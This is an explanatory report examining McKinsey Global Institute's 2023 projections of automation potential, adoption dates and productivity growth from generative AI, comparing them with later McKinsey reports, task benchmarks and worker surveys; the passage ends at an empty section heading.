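# McKinsey Global Institute's 2023 Projections of Automation and Productivity Growth from Generative AI

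## What McKinsey projected in 2023 and what it revised

On June 14, 2023, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the research arm of the management consultancy McKinsey & Company, published new estimates of how generative AI could affect work. Generative AI uses large general-purpose models to produce text, images, code or other content. ChatGPT, the best-known example, had been released less than seven months earlier.

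McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* contains three estimates that people often confuse. Existing technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of working time. At some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, machines could actually be doing half of the work that people did in 2023. Generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth through 2040. The first two estimates revise figures from 2017, and the third was new.

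### The institute and the authors

MGI was founded in 1990 and writes for company and policy leaders. The June 2023 report describes its research as funded by McKinsey's partners and not commissioned. *Agents, robots, and us*, a later MGI report by Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), adds that no business, government or other institution pays for the work, that MGI gives the results away, and that its own directors and partners decide what goes into them.

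This arrangement stops a client from buying a finding, but it does much less to guard against the firm's own interest. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and the partners who fund MGI earn their living from the firm's sales. An estimate that technology could take over most working time helps sell that advice. That is a reason to examine the assumptions before the headline, though it doesn't show that any number is wrong. The projected productivity gain of 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year is also modest for a firm that benefits from interest in AI.

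The press preferred a larger figure. Fortune's article on the release, *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023), used the top of McKinsey's range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in its headline. McKinsey reached that range by a separate method, adding up the benefits of 63 business uses of generative AI.

Michael Chui and seven colleagues wrote the June 2023 report. Anu Madgavkar, an MGI partner whose name often appears beside these figures, is not among the eight or in the acknowledgments. The association comes from her work on related MGI reports. She, Chui and five others wrote MGI's report on the US labor market a month later (McKinsey, 2023). She and Chui also co-wrote the November 2025 report by Yee and colleagues, which estimates that technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours. In May 2026 she co-wrote a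 European counterpart, *Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026). The matching figure there is 58 percent across ten countries, according to McKinsey's *What Europe's AI moment means for competitiveness*.

Madgavkar also presents this research in public. *McKinsey partner says up to 50% of work hours could be transformed* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes her at a Fortune conference as expecting 30 to 50 percent of a person's work hours to "transform and change" within three to five years. But the 2023 estimates are the work of Chui and his co-authors and should be credited to them. Madgavkar also did not co-write MGI's newest US report, *Workforce in motion*, which Ramírez, Ellingrud and three colleagues (2026) published in September.

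### The 2017 estimates

The June 2023 report updates research that MGI began in 2017 with the report *A future that works*. MGI was studying how quickly workplaces would adopt robots and AI, and how this would affect employment and productivity around the world.

McKinsey's main methodological choice was to count activities instead of jobs. *Harnessing automation for a future that works*, a summary of the 2017 findings, explains that every occupation mixes several kinds of activity, each of which makes different demands on a machine. A shop assistant, for example, greets customers, answers questions about products, takes payment and restocks shelves. A machine may be able to do some of these activities but not others, so whether it can do the job is mostly a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no question.

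Estimates of how much work can be automated depend heavily on whether they count tasks or whole jobs. If ten workers each spend half of their time on tasks that a machine could do, half of all working time could be automated, but none of the ten jobs could be automated entirely. MGI found a similar pattern in the real economy. About half of the activities that people are paid to do, worth almost $15 trillion in wages, could in principle be automated by adapting technology that had already been demonstrated, but fewer than 5 percent of occupations were candidates for full automation.

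MGI bases its count on detailed work activities, such as "greet customers." O\*NET, a US government database, divides each occupation into these activities. The 2023 analysis covers about 2,100 activities across some 850 occupations.

In 2017, MGI considered the work most exposed to automation to be physical tasks in predictable settings and the collection and processing of data. Together these made up 51 percent of activities in the US economy. MGI thought that half of the work done at the time could be automated by 2055, though this could happen up to 20 years earlier or later. The factors it expected to slow automation included the cost of the technology, the supply of labor, and whether regulators and the public would accept it.

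MGI also estimated that automation could raise global productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year, assuming that people who lost work to machines would find other work. As a precedent, it cited the long move out of farming in the 20th century, which did not lead to lasting mass unemployment. It said it could not be certain that the same would happen again.

### The 2023 revision

McKinsey attributes the rise in its 2023 estimate of technical potential largely to generative AI's ability to understand ordinary language, which much office and professional work requires. Its other estimates changed partly because they depend on this one.

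| Estimate | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time that existing technology could automate | About 50 percent | 60 to 70 percent |
| When automation reaches half of current work activities | 2035 to 2070, midpoint about 2053 | 2030 to 2060, midpoint 2045 |
| Addition to yearly productivity growth, all automation | 0.8 to 1.4 percent | 0.5 to 3.4 percent (2023 to 2040) |
| Part of that addition due to generative AI | No estimate | 0.1 to 0.6 percent |

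The 60 to 70 percent estimate covers all existing technology, including generative AI, robots, conventional software and older kinds of AI. McKinsey did not claim that generative AI alone could do two-thirds of the world's work. The rise of 10 to 20 percentage points from the 2017 estimate is a better guide to what generative AI added.

The 2017 column uses McKinsey's 2023 restatement of its earlier result, which differs slightly from the "2055, give or take 20 years" of the 2017 summary. McKinsey describes the change as an acceleration of roughly a decade. It is eight years measured from the restated midpoint and ten measured from the original 2055. The early end of the range moved by five years and the late end by ten, so the slow scenario changed more than the fast one. "Current work" means the activities people performed in 2016 in the older estimate and those they performed in 2023 in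 the newer one. Neither estimate covers tasks that people take up later.

Both ranges come from running a model twice. In the early scenario, McKinsey sets every parameter for the fastest plausible automation, and in the late scenario, for the slowest. The midpoint scenario is the average of the two, so its date of 2045 is halfway between 2030 and 2060. McKinsey has not assigned a probability to that or any other year, so the calculation doesn't establish 2045 as McKinsey's best guess.

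The percentages in the productivity rows are additions to a growth rate. If output per worker would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, generative AI would raise that to between 1.1 and 1.6 percent. The range for all automation is far wider than in 2017 because the bottom fell and the top more than doubled. Generative AI accounts for a fairly small part of the growth from all automation, and the rest comes from the other technologies McKinsey counts.

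### Potential, adoption, output and jobs

A sentence like "AI will automate half of work" can mean any of four things: what technology could do, what employers will actually use it for, how much more the economy will produce, or how many people will lose their jobs. McKinsey's example of an affected occupation, the college teacher of English language and literature, helps to distinguish them. This teacher's activities include preparing tests and evaluating student work. McKinsey suggests that software might at first draft this material for the teacher to edit, and that its drafts might later need far less editing.

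In this invented example, she works 2,080 hours a year, which McKinsey counts as one full-time equivalent (FTE), and spends 520 of them, a quarter, on tests and grading.

If existing software can do those two tasks as well as the job requires, her work has what McKinsey calls a technical automation potential of 25 percent. This is the share of working time spent on activities that existing technology could perform in principle, regardless of its cost or whether anyone uses it. Her figure would be the same if the software cost more than her salary or her college had never heard of it. Yee and colleagues also count technology that has worked only in a laboratory, so the potential can be high even if no workplace has changed.

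Automation adoption is the share of working time actually automated by a given year in McKinsey's model. If one college in five uses the software fully, and the others don't use it because of its price, faculty rules or simple delay, adoption among teachers like her is 5 percent, against a potential of 25 percent. To estimate adoption from potential, the model accounts for the time needed to build a working product, the product's cost compared with wages, and the time it takes to spread. McKinsey calculates the spread with the Bass diffusion model, a formula in which independent adopters and imitation drive a new product's uptake along an S-shaped curve.

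McKinsey's results also show a large gap between potential and adoption. Against a potential of 60 to 70 percent in 2023, the midpoint scenario had only about a quarter to a third of work activities changing over the following decade. A target date usually indicates that a figure describes adoption. The October 2026 headline of Estrada (2026), *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*, includes one, so it is a claim about adoption. The 57 percent figure from Yee and colleagues has no target date and describes what technology could already do in 2025. Both figures are roughly half of US work hours, so one could easily be mistaken for confirmation of the other.

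The economic gain depends on how the teacher uses the time she saves. Labor productivity is output per unit of labor, which McKinsey measures as GDP per FTE. If the software grades as well as she did and she spends the 520 hours tutoring students, as McKinsey suggests she might, the college gets 2,600 hours' worth of teaching from 2,080 hours of labor, and her productivity rises by 25 percent. If she spends those hours in meetings instead, her productivity does not rise, even though automation potential and adoption are the same in both cases. McKinsey's growth estimates therefore hold only if the people affected move to activities in which they are at least as productive as they were in 2022.

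Output per worker doesn't account for the cost of the software. Several other estimates therefore use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. TFP is a narrower measure and usually gives a smaller number for the same change, so a TFP forecast can't be compared directly with McKinsey's 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

None of McKinsey's three estimates is a count of lost jobs. Four teachers like her would together free 2,080 hours, equal to one full-time post. The college could then admit more students with the same staff, give existing students more attention, or leave the next vacancy unfilled. The outcome depends on enrollment, budgets and contracts, so it can't be predicted from how well the software grades essays alone.

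McKinsey Global Institute's *The next competitive edge in business* calls its finding about half of US work hours "striking but easily misunderstood", and again explains that it does not mean half of all jobs will vanish. MGI counts people in separate work, where it mostly counts moves between occupations. In its July 2023 report, it expected another 12 million such moves in the United States by 2030, after more than 8 million between 2019 and 2022.

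Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change occupations, with a range of 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast adoption goes and how it affects labor demand. They also think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but they estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who have to change occupations could do so with little or no retraining.

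## The share of working time that technology could automate

McKinsey estimated technical automation potential at 60 to 70 percent of working time by comparing ratings of how well a worker must perform to do each activity with ratings of how well machines can perform. It did not try out software on each activity.

### How McKinsey scores an activity

McKinsey describes each of the roughly 2,100 detailed work activities in terms of 18 capabilities, including sensory perception, logical reasoning, understanding natural language, sensing emotions and fine motor skills. For each activity, McKinsey assigns every capability one of four required levels: not required, below the human median, median, or top quartile (as good as the best quarter of people).

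An algorithm produced a first version of the almost 38,000 ratings by matching keywords to the titles of the activities, and people then corrected them. McKinsey also surveyed experts about when technology would reach each level of each capability.

An activity counts as automatable if technology has reached the level it requires on all 18 capabilities. An occupation's automation potential is the share of its working time spent on automatable activities.

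Suppose an insurance claims handler's job consists of four activities, and machines meet every requirement of her desk work except understanding language as well as the median person.

| Activity | Share of her time | Hardest requirement | Automatable at first? | Automatable once machines reach median language understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter claim details in a database | 20 percent | Below-median language understanding | Yes | Yes |
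| Sort letters from policyholders | 30 percent | Median language understanding | No | Yes |
| Answer routine queries in writing | 20 percent | Median language understanding | No | Yes |
| Inspect damaged houses | 30 percent | Median mobility and fine motor skills | No | No |

When machines' language ability improves by one level, the worker's automation potential jumps from 20 to 70 percent, because software that was almost good enough at reading letters added nothing to the score. This makes the method sensitive to error. If the experts have rated machines one level too high on language, her true figure is still 20 percent.

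McKinsey had earlier estimated that technology might match the median person's understanding of language in 2027 at the earliest. In its 2023 report, it moved that date up to the year of the report, so activities for which this was the only missing capability immediately counted as automatable.

McKinsey estimates that activities requiring an understanding of natural language take up 25 percent of total work time, and that about 40 percent of activities require at least a median human understanding of language. The two figures can't be compared directly because one is a share of hours and the other a share of activities. Neither measures how much generative AI added to the share of work that could be automated, because many of these activities also require capabilities that machines still lack.

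### Which kinds of work moved

In the midpoint scenario, technology could automate 63 percent of all working time with generative AI, up from 51 percent without it. The increase was very uneven, according to the 2023 figures that McKinsey republished in *Automatic for the people*.

| Kind of activity | Without generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 24.5 percent | 58.5 percent |
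| Managing people | 15.5 percent | 49 percent |
| Dealing with stakeholders | 24 percent | 45 percent |
| Processing data | 73 percent | 90.5 percent |
| Collecting data | 68 percent | 79 percent |
| Unpredictable physical work | About 45 percent | 46 percent |
| Predictable physical work | 72.5 percent | 73 percent |

The share of working time that technology could automate rose by more than 30 percentage points for both expertise and management, but barely changed for physical work. This fits the scoring rule, under which a better language model doesn't help with an activity that fails on dexterity.

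The most surprising rating is for managing people. In 2017 this work looked the safest from automation, but in 2023 McKinsey rated almost half of it as automatable. Much of a manager's day does consist of reading, writing and planning, but the rating covers only technical potential and doesn't account for whether staff would accept a machine as their manager.

The pattern by education follows from the pattern by activity. Potential rose most in occupations that require the most schooling, but those occupations are still the least automatable. According to McKinsey's *Gen AI flips the script?*, technology including generative AI could automate 57 percent of working time in occupations at the level of a master's degree or higher, 60 percent for a bachelor's degree, 62 percent for an associate's degree, 65 percent for some college, 64 percent for a high school diploma and 63 percent for no diploma.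 All six levels are now within eight points of each other.

### Why the later figures look lower

McKinsey's later estimates of 57 percent for the United States and 58 percent for ten European countries appear to be a downward revision of its 2023 estimate of 60 to 70 percent, which would be odd after years of rapid progress in AI.

Notes in the newer reports explain the drop. Yee and colleagues state under a chart that their 57 percent is the "late scenario of expert estimates" and that the early scenario for the United States is 65 percent. In an endnote, they give 60 to 70 percent as the early scenario for the whole world. Johansson and colleagues attach the same kind of note to the European figure and also describe the 60 to 70 percent as global. The newer headlines therefore use the late, more cautious scenario, and McKinsey now labels the 2023 headline as the early, more optimistic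 one. The early US figure of 65 percent is in the middle of the 2023 range, so there is no drop when early scenarios are compared.

The 63 percent total from 2023 lies within the 60 to 70 percent range, but McKinsey presented it as a midpoint, not as an early scenario, so the labels still don't match exactly. The newer US figures, 57 and 65 percent, average 61 percent. McKinsey does not publish that average, and it may not cover the same workforce as the 63 percent figure, but the two are close enough to suggest that the underlying assessment changed little.

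If technology did not regress, it did not visibly advance either, which is also strange. Part of the reason is timing, since the US report came out in late 2025 but its charts date the potential to 2024. The four-step scale may also contribute. Once machines are rated median at language, their score stays the same until they reach the top quartile, so a model can become far more useful without changing McKinsey's percentage.

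Yee and colleagues divide the US figure of 57 percent into 44 points for "agents", their word for any machine that does nonphysical work, and 13 points for robots. Nonphysical work takes up 65 percent of US hours and physical work 35 percent, so technology could do about two-thirds of the nonphysical hours and a little over a third of the physical ones. The physical share is lower than either of the 2023 figures for physical work, probably partly because the scenario is stricter and partly because the newer analysis counts all activities that need any physical capability as physical.

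Whether work requires social and emotional skills affects its potential for automation even more than whether it is physical. About 32 percent of US hours require these skills, and Yee and colleagues rate only 9 of those 32 percentage points as automatable. Of the remaining 68 percent of hours, about 70 percent are automatable.

Within Europe, estimates range from a low of 54 percent in the United Kingdom to a high of 64 percent. Johansson and colleagues attribute these differences to each country's mix of occupations and industries. The McKinsey Global Institute also finds 57 percent for 15 Latin American countries. The estimates for the three regions are within one point of each other, but this is not strong confirmation because they share sources of error. The European estimate uses the American database O\*NET to describe work, and if the experts overrate what machines can do, the estimates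 for all three regions will be too high.

### How far the premises hold

McKinsey's estimates rest on expert judgment, and it addresses doubts about that judgment by giving a range. For the United States, the estimates based on cautious and optimistic experts differ by eight percentage points. The range covers disagreement among the experts McKinsey asked, but not mistakes they share. They have shared one before, since McKinsey later judged that machines had reached the median human level of language understanding four years before the earliest date in its previous research. That error made the old estimate too low, so the experts do not always exaggerate, as critics who distrust them might assume.

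A harder problem is the division of work into separate capabilities. A machine may understand language and reason at the median level and still fail to combine the two over a long job. Small errors add up, so software that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a ten-step task without error only about 60 percent of the time. McKinsey partly concedes this. In 2023 it described the potential as what could happen by "integrating" existing technologies, and its adoption model allows time for building a working product. But that allowance delays the date of adoption without lowering the percentage of working time counted as automatable. If nobody yet knows how to integrate the technologies for an activity, that activity is not really within reach of existing technology.

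Yee and colleagues give radiology as an example. AI has rapidly improved at reading medical images, yet the number of US radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while deploying hundreds of AI models. Employment is a poor test of technical potential because demand for scans also grew, but the case shows how much of an occupation can remain after software becomes good at its best-known task.

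Dividing work into capabilities can also make the estimate too low. McKinsey determines what an activity requires from how people perform it now, but machines often succeed by doing the job differently. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates with hot water and a rack, without the dexterity a person needs. A rating based on human methods will miss some of these cases.

Scoring activities by title can make ratings too high or too low. "Evaluate student work," for example, covers both a spelling test and a doctoral thesis. Human reviewers can correct the algorithm's wrong keyword matches, but each title still gets a single rating that covers all versions of the work.

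McKinsey also counts technology that has worked only in a laboratory, which matters most for robots. Yee and colleagues note that most humanoid robots run for two to four hours on a charge and that advanced, safe models cost $150,000 to $500,000, while large-scale use would probably require a price of $20,000 to $50,000. Technical potential excludes price by definition, but it does depend on reliability, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how often a machine fails in routine use. McKinsey's defense is that it is estimating what is technically possible, not forecasting use. That is fair, but "currently demonstrated technologies could, in theory" is a much weaker claim than most readers take from "57 percent of work hours."

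### An earlier estimate that asked about tasks directly

Three months before McKinsey's 2023 report, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had tried a simpler approach, without a list of capabilities. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) asked human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without loss of quality. They called a task exposed if it could, and separately rated tasks that would need extra software built around the model.

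"GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 paper, estimated that US workers could complete about 15 percent of their tasks significantly faster, at the same quality, with a language model alone. With additional software built on the model, the share rose to between 47 and 56 percent. Around 80 percent of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected.

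The upper figures are similar to McKinsey's, but they count tasks that would take half as long and still need a person for the remaining time, whereas McKinsey estimates whether technology could perform the activity. Eloundou and colleagues also left out robots and older kinds of automation. Their most useful finding for judging McKinsey's number is the gap between 15 percent and roughly 50 percent, which shows that most of the potential depended on software that people had yet to build, the same integration problem as before. Like McKinsey, they collected opinions about what a model could do rather than testing it on the work.

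### Tests on whole paid tasks

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI models on tasks drawn from real jobs. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Other experts then compared each model's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first round, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

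These results support McKinsey's high scores for desk work, and their rapid rise suggests that a rating dated to 2024 is now too low. But each task comes with its instructions and files already in order, and the model produces one deliverable. The tasks seldom require the model to work out what the client wants, which can be half the job.

Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues (2025) set a much harder test in the *Remote Labor Index*. They gathered 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, along with the original briefs and the work the clients had paid for. The median project took a person about 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and consider it at least as good as the human's. In October 2025 the best system, the agent Manus, passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Common failures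 included damaged files, missing pieces and work of amateur quality.

Those systems are more than a year old, so the 2.5 percent doesn't show what AI can do in late 2026. But it is a fair check on McKinsey's 57 percent, because the systems were newer than the technology McKinsey had rated. Some of the contrast comes from the sample and the grading. The projects lean toward design and multimedia, where models were weak, and one missing file fails an entire project even if software did most of the hours of work well. McKinsey would count those hours even if the client still lacked a finished building plan.

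Neither test measures a share of working time, so neither result can be compared directly with the 60 to 70 percent estimate. A comparable test would have to sample tasks in proportion to the hours people spend on them, including the short, dull tasks that professionals wouldn't submit as work samples and clients wouldn't post on a freelance site.

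## How the model dates the automation of half of today's work

The estimate of 2030 to 2060 is for when automation will be adopted, so McKinsey has to estimate how long employers will take to start using machines that can do the work. It runs the calculation for 47 countries, which it says have about 80 percent of the world's employment, and looks for the year in which the automated share of today's work across all of them passes 50 percent.

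### From capability to use

Each activity goes through four stages in the model. First, technology has to reach the required level on every capability, which McKinsey dates using the same expert ratings it uses to estimate technical potential. Then somebody has to build a working product. An insurer that wants a language model to handle its mail, for example, also needs software that opens each letter, finds the policy, updates the right record and passes odd cases to a person.

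In the third stage, the product's cost has to fall below the local wage for the work. The fourth stage begins only after that, when the product spreads from the first employers to the rest.

McKinsey sets the starting cost at 20 to 70 percent of the highest hourly wage for solutions that need hardware, such as robots, and at 0 to 20 percent for software alone. It then lowers the cost by 16.0 percent a year for hardware and 5.3 percent a year for software.

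Suppose the highest wage is $50 an hour and a robot starts at 70 percent of that, or $35. If wages stay fixed, the robot is immediately cheaper than a worker paid $40. Its cost falls to $10.33 an hour after seven years, and it becomes cheaper than a worker paid $10 a few months later. It takes about 14 years to become cheaper than a worker paid $3. This is why the model has poorer countries automating later, even though the same machines are on sale there.

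For software, the result depends heavily on the starting cost. A program that starts at 20 percent of the $50 wage costs $10 an hour, and if that cost falls 5.3 percent a year, it takes about 22 years to drop below $3. If the cost starts at zero, there is no wait. Both values are within McKinsey's range, so in low-wage countries this assumption alone can shift the date an office task is automated by two decades.

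### The adoption curve

McKinsey models the last stage with the Bass diffusion model, which gives the share of eventual adopters who have taken up a product after t years:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The parameter p measures how readily employers adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly they imitate others. Among employers who have not yet adopted, the rate of adoption at any moment is p + qF(t). At the start there is nobody to imitate, so only p matters. As the share of adopters F(t) grows, imitation drives more of the adoption and the curve steepens. It flattens when few employers are left to adopt.

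McKinsey fitted its adoption curves to 16 past technologies, ranging from pacemakers to smartphones. The fast curve reaches half of its final adoption in about 5 years and levels off after about 8. The slow curve reaches half in about 16 years and levels off after about 27.

The values p = 0.03 and q = 0.58 reproduce the fast halfway time, and p = 0.01 and q = 0.175 reproduce the slow one. These values are illustrative, not McKinsey's own, but they show how much the two curves differ.

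| Years after the product starts to spread | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 | 50 percent | 8 percent |
| 10 | 96 percent | 22 percent |
| 16 | Nearly 100 percent | 50 percent |
| 27 | Nearly 100 percent | 89 percent |

The time each stage takes adds up. For example, if technology could do a physical task in 2023 and a company needed two years to turn it into a product, the product would arrive in 2025, starting at $35 an hour.

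| Local wage | Wait until the machine is cheaper | Half of employers use it, fast curve | Half of employers use it, slow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour | 3 years | 2033 | 2044 |
| $10 an hour | 7 years | 2037 | 2048 |
| $3 an hour | 14 years | 2044 | 2055 |

In this hypothetical example, the date varies by 22 years even though everyone agrees on what the machine can do. Progress in AI research directly affects the first stage and may shorten the second, but the last two stages take up much of the time.

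### What 2030, 2045 and 2060 mean

McKinsey gets the dates of 2030 and 2060 by setting four parameters to their extremes at the same time: technical potential, the time needed to build products, cost and the speed of adoption. The range between the two dates is not a confidence interval.

If the four parameters were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of being as favorable as in the early run, all four would be that favorable only once in 10,000 cases. But they are probably linked, since better AI can also help engineers build products faster and more cheaply. The extremes are therefore more likely than that, but no one can calculate a probability from the range. The true date could also fall outside the range, which doesn't account for adoption speeds outside the historical sample or for stages that the model leaves out.

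Automating half of all work is also a high threshold. In McKinsey's midpoint scenario, technology in 2023 could automate 63 percent of working time, so automating 50 percent would use nearly four-fifths of that potential. With the illustrative values above, adoption takes about seven years to reach that level on the fast curve and about 23 on the slow curve. Starting from 2023, it would reach that level in 2030 or 2046, with no time allowed for building products or waiting for them to become cheap. The early date of 2030 is therefore possible only if almost everything was ready in 2023 or technical potential keeps rising quickly. The late date of 2060 allows about 14 more years of delay.

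The eight-year gap between the restated 2017 midpoint and 2045 reflects a change in the work being measured as well as faster technology. McKinsey based the older estimate on the activities and occupations of 2016 and the newer one on those of 2021, so "today's work" in the 2023 report means the work of 2021. A workforce with more office staff and fewer machine operators, for example, would have a different midpoint even if technology had not improved.

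The early scenario changed more than its five-year shift suggests. In MGI's late-2017 scenarios for 46 countries, machines displaced between almost none and a third of work activities by 2030. In the early scenario of 2023, the share by that year is half.

### Objections to the model

AI software may spread faster than any of the 16 technologies in the sample. Hospitals have to train surgeons to implant pacemakers, and phone companies have to build masts, but an employer can give its whole staff a chatbot in an afternoon. The assumed cost decline of 5.3 percent a year also looks slow. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, a drop that would take about a century at the assumed rate.

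McKinsey can answer that its early run already assumes fast adoption and that software may start at no cost. It also estimates the price of a complete solution, of which the AI model is only one part. The insurer in the example still pays to connect its old databases, check the results and retrain its staff, and none of these got 280 times cheaper. In November 2025 the McKinsey Global Institute still wrote that "adoption may take decades." This is a reasonable defense of the slow curve but a weaker one of the fast curve, which is meant to show the fastest plausible case yet does not allow for AI being adopted faster than past technologies.

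Another objection is that the model holds work fixed. Suppose people do 100 hours of work, machines take over 50 of them, and people fill the freed time with 50 hours of new tasks. The model counts half of the work as automated, but people still work 100 hours, and machines do only a third of the new total of 150. Limiting the model to current activities makes the estimate possible, since nobody can rate tasks that don't exist yet, and MGI deals with new work separately. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of US workers could need some "reinvention" because new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time. If so, "half of today's work" will describe the economy less and less well as the date approaches.

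The model also leaves out the effect of automation on wages. Workers displaced by machines compete for the remaining jobs, which can lower pay in those jobs and reduce the savings from automating them. Ramírez and colleagues find that more than 70 percent of the US employment in decline is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the wage scale, which would encourage this effect. But they also expect an aging population to leave the country with fewer workers in 2035 than today, which would raise wages and lead to earlier automation.

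The omission matters little for hardware. If wages fell by 20 percent, a robot whose price drops 16 percent a year would take only 1.3 more years to become cheaper than human labor. Software whose price drops 5.3 percent a year would take about four more years. The effect on office work in poorer countries could therefore be noticeable, but only where software is not already cheaper than labor.

### Later projections for the United States

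A month later, McKinsey's report on the US labor market (2023) estimated that automation could take over 29.5 percent of US working hours by 2030 in the midpoint scenario, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI. In 2024, McKinsey Global Institute's *A new future of work* kept the US figure at about 30 percent and estimated 27 percent for Europe.

According to Estrada, MGI's September 2026 report, *Workforce in motion*, estimates that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade and about 80 percent of current hours in office and administrative support by 2035.

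The US date of 2035 is consistent with the global midpoint of 2045, because high American wages make automation cost-effective earlier. The ten-year gap therefore doesn't show that McKinsey has moved its date forward. In the invented robot example, raising the wage from $3 to $20 brings automation forward by 11 years with no change in technology.

The new figure also looks less like a revision when compared with McKinsey's own US projections. A rise from 30 percent in 2030 to just over 50 percent in 2035 is about four percentage points a year, as one would expect on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The 2023 model may already have implied a similar rise.

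The new projection requires fast adoption, however. If the share of US hours that McKinsey rates as automatable stayed at 57 percent, employers would have to use almost nine-tenths of that potential to automate half of all hours. That would take about eight years on the illustrative fast curve and about 26 on the slow one. Even if technical potential rose to 80 percent of hours, the slow curve would take almost 19 years. For "more than half by 2035" to hold, businesses must adopt AI at close to the fastest historical pace, or much of the adoption must already be under way.

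Ramírez and colleagues describe their results as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change." In their base estimate, automation would take over more than half of work hours but reduce labor demand by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, or somewhat less than a quarter of current employment.

### How much work AI does now

Surveys of workers offer some check on these curves, though they measure something different. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that US workers spent 5.7 percent of work hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. Workers reported saving time equal to 1.6 percent of all work hours, including the hours of people who did not use AI. That is about 17 minutes saved for each hour of use.

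In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found similarly small time savings in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the records showed no measurable change in earnings or hours through 2024. Some of the saved time went into new tasks. Teachers, for example, checked whether students had used a chatbot for their homework.

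The 5.7 percent is too high as a measure of automation by generative AI because it includes work that people still do themselves while using AI. A lawyer who spends an hour drafting a contract with a chatbot has still worked for an hour, and McKinsey's model would count at most the part of the job that the software took over. The time saved is closer to what the model counts, but it can be too low. If an insurer's software settles simple claims unsupervised, no worker reports using AI or saving time. The surveys also leave out robots and conventional software, which McKinsey includes.

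With those limits in mind, the US savings can be compared with the adoption curves. The 1.6 percent of hours saved is a little under 4 percent of the 44 percentage points of US technical potential that McKinsey attributes to machines doing nonphysical work. If adoption started with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the illustrative fast curve would have reached about 18 percent by August 2025, and the slow curve about 3.5 percent, which matches the survey almost exactly.

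But the result depends on the starting date. In McKinsey's model, adoption starts only once someone has built a finished product, and a chatbot on its own is not one for most office work. If useful products arrived in the autumn of 2024, the fast curve would also give about 4 percent by August 2025. The two curves are close together near the start and separate quickly afterward, so surveys from 2026 and 2027 are much more useful for distinguishing them. AI agents have also become far more capable since August 2025, which could raise both the hours of use and the time saved per hour.

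The early date of 2030 already looks hard to meet. If the United States had used 4 percent of its automation potential in August 2025 and followed the fast curve from there, it would pass four-fifths at about the end of 2031. High wages encourage automation in the United States, whereas the 2030 date is for the whole world. Meeting that date would take faster adoption than McKinsey's fast curve, or a large amount of automation that workers don't see and surveys don't record.

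## The estimate of 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year in productivity growth

McKinsey bases its productivity estimate on the hours of work that its adoption model projects will be automated, so any error in the adoption dates carries over into the estimate. To convert those hours into growth, McKinsey also has to decide what a freed hour of work is worth.

Even small differences in annual productivity growth compound over time. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a US Congressional Budget Office projection that an extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would leave the country's ratio of debt to GDP about 40 percent lower by 2052.

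### From automated hours to growth

McKinsey converts the automated hours into FTEs, multiplies them by GDP per FTE and adds the result to GDP in 2022. It then expresses the increase as a steady yearly rate from 2022 to 2040. If the workforce stays the same size and machines take over a share *a* of its work, the formula is:

Yearly growth = (1 + a)^(1/18) − 1

A hypothetical country has 1,000 full-time workers who each produce $100,000 a year, for a GDP of $100 million. By 2040, machines do the work of 200 of them. Those 200 people move to other jobs and again produce $100,000 each, while the machines produce what they used to. GDP rises to $120 million with the same 1,000 workers, which is 20 percent more per worker, or about 1 percent a year.

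McKinsey estimates that automation, including generative AI, would raise global productivity by 0.5 percent a year in the late scenario and 3.4 percent in the early one. It calculates generative AI's share by running the model with and without generative AI and taking the difference, which is 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the total in either scenario, and the rest comes from automation that McKinsey expected without generative AI.

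McKinsey had already expected machines to learn to handle language, from 2027 at the earliest, so the run without generative AI still includes that ability eventually. If that run keeps the older dates, the 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points partly measure how much sooner automation arrives, and less of the figure reflects work that only generative AI could ever do.

### How much automation each scenario assumes

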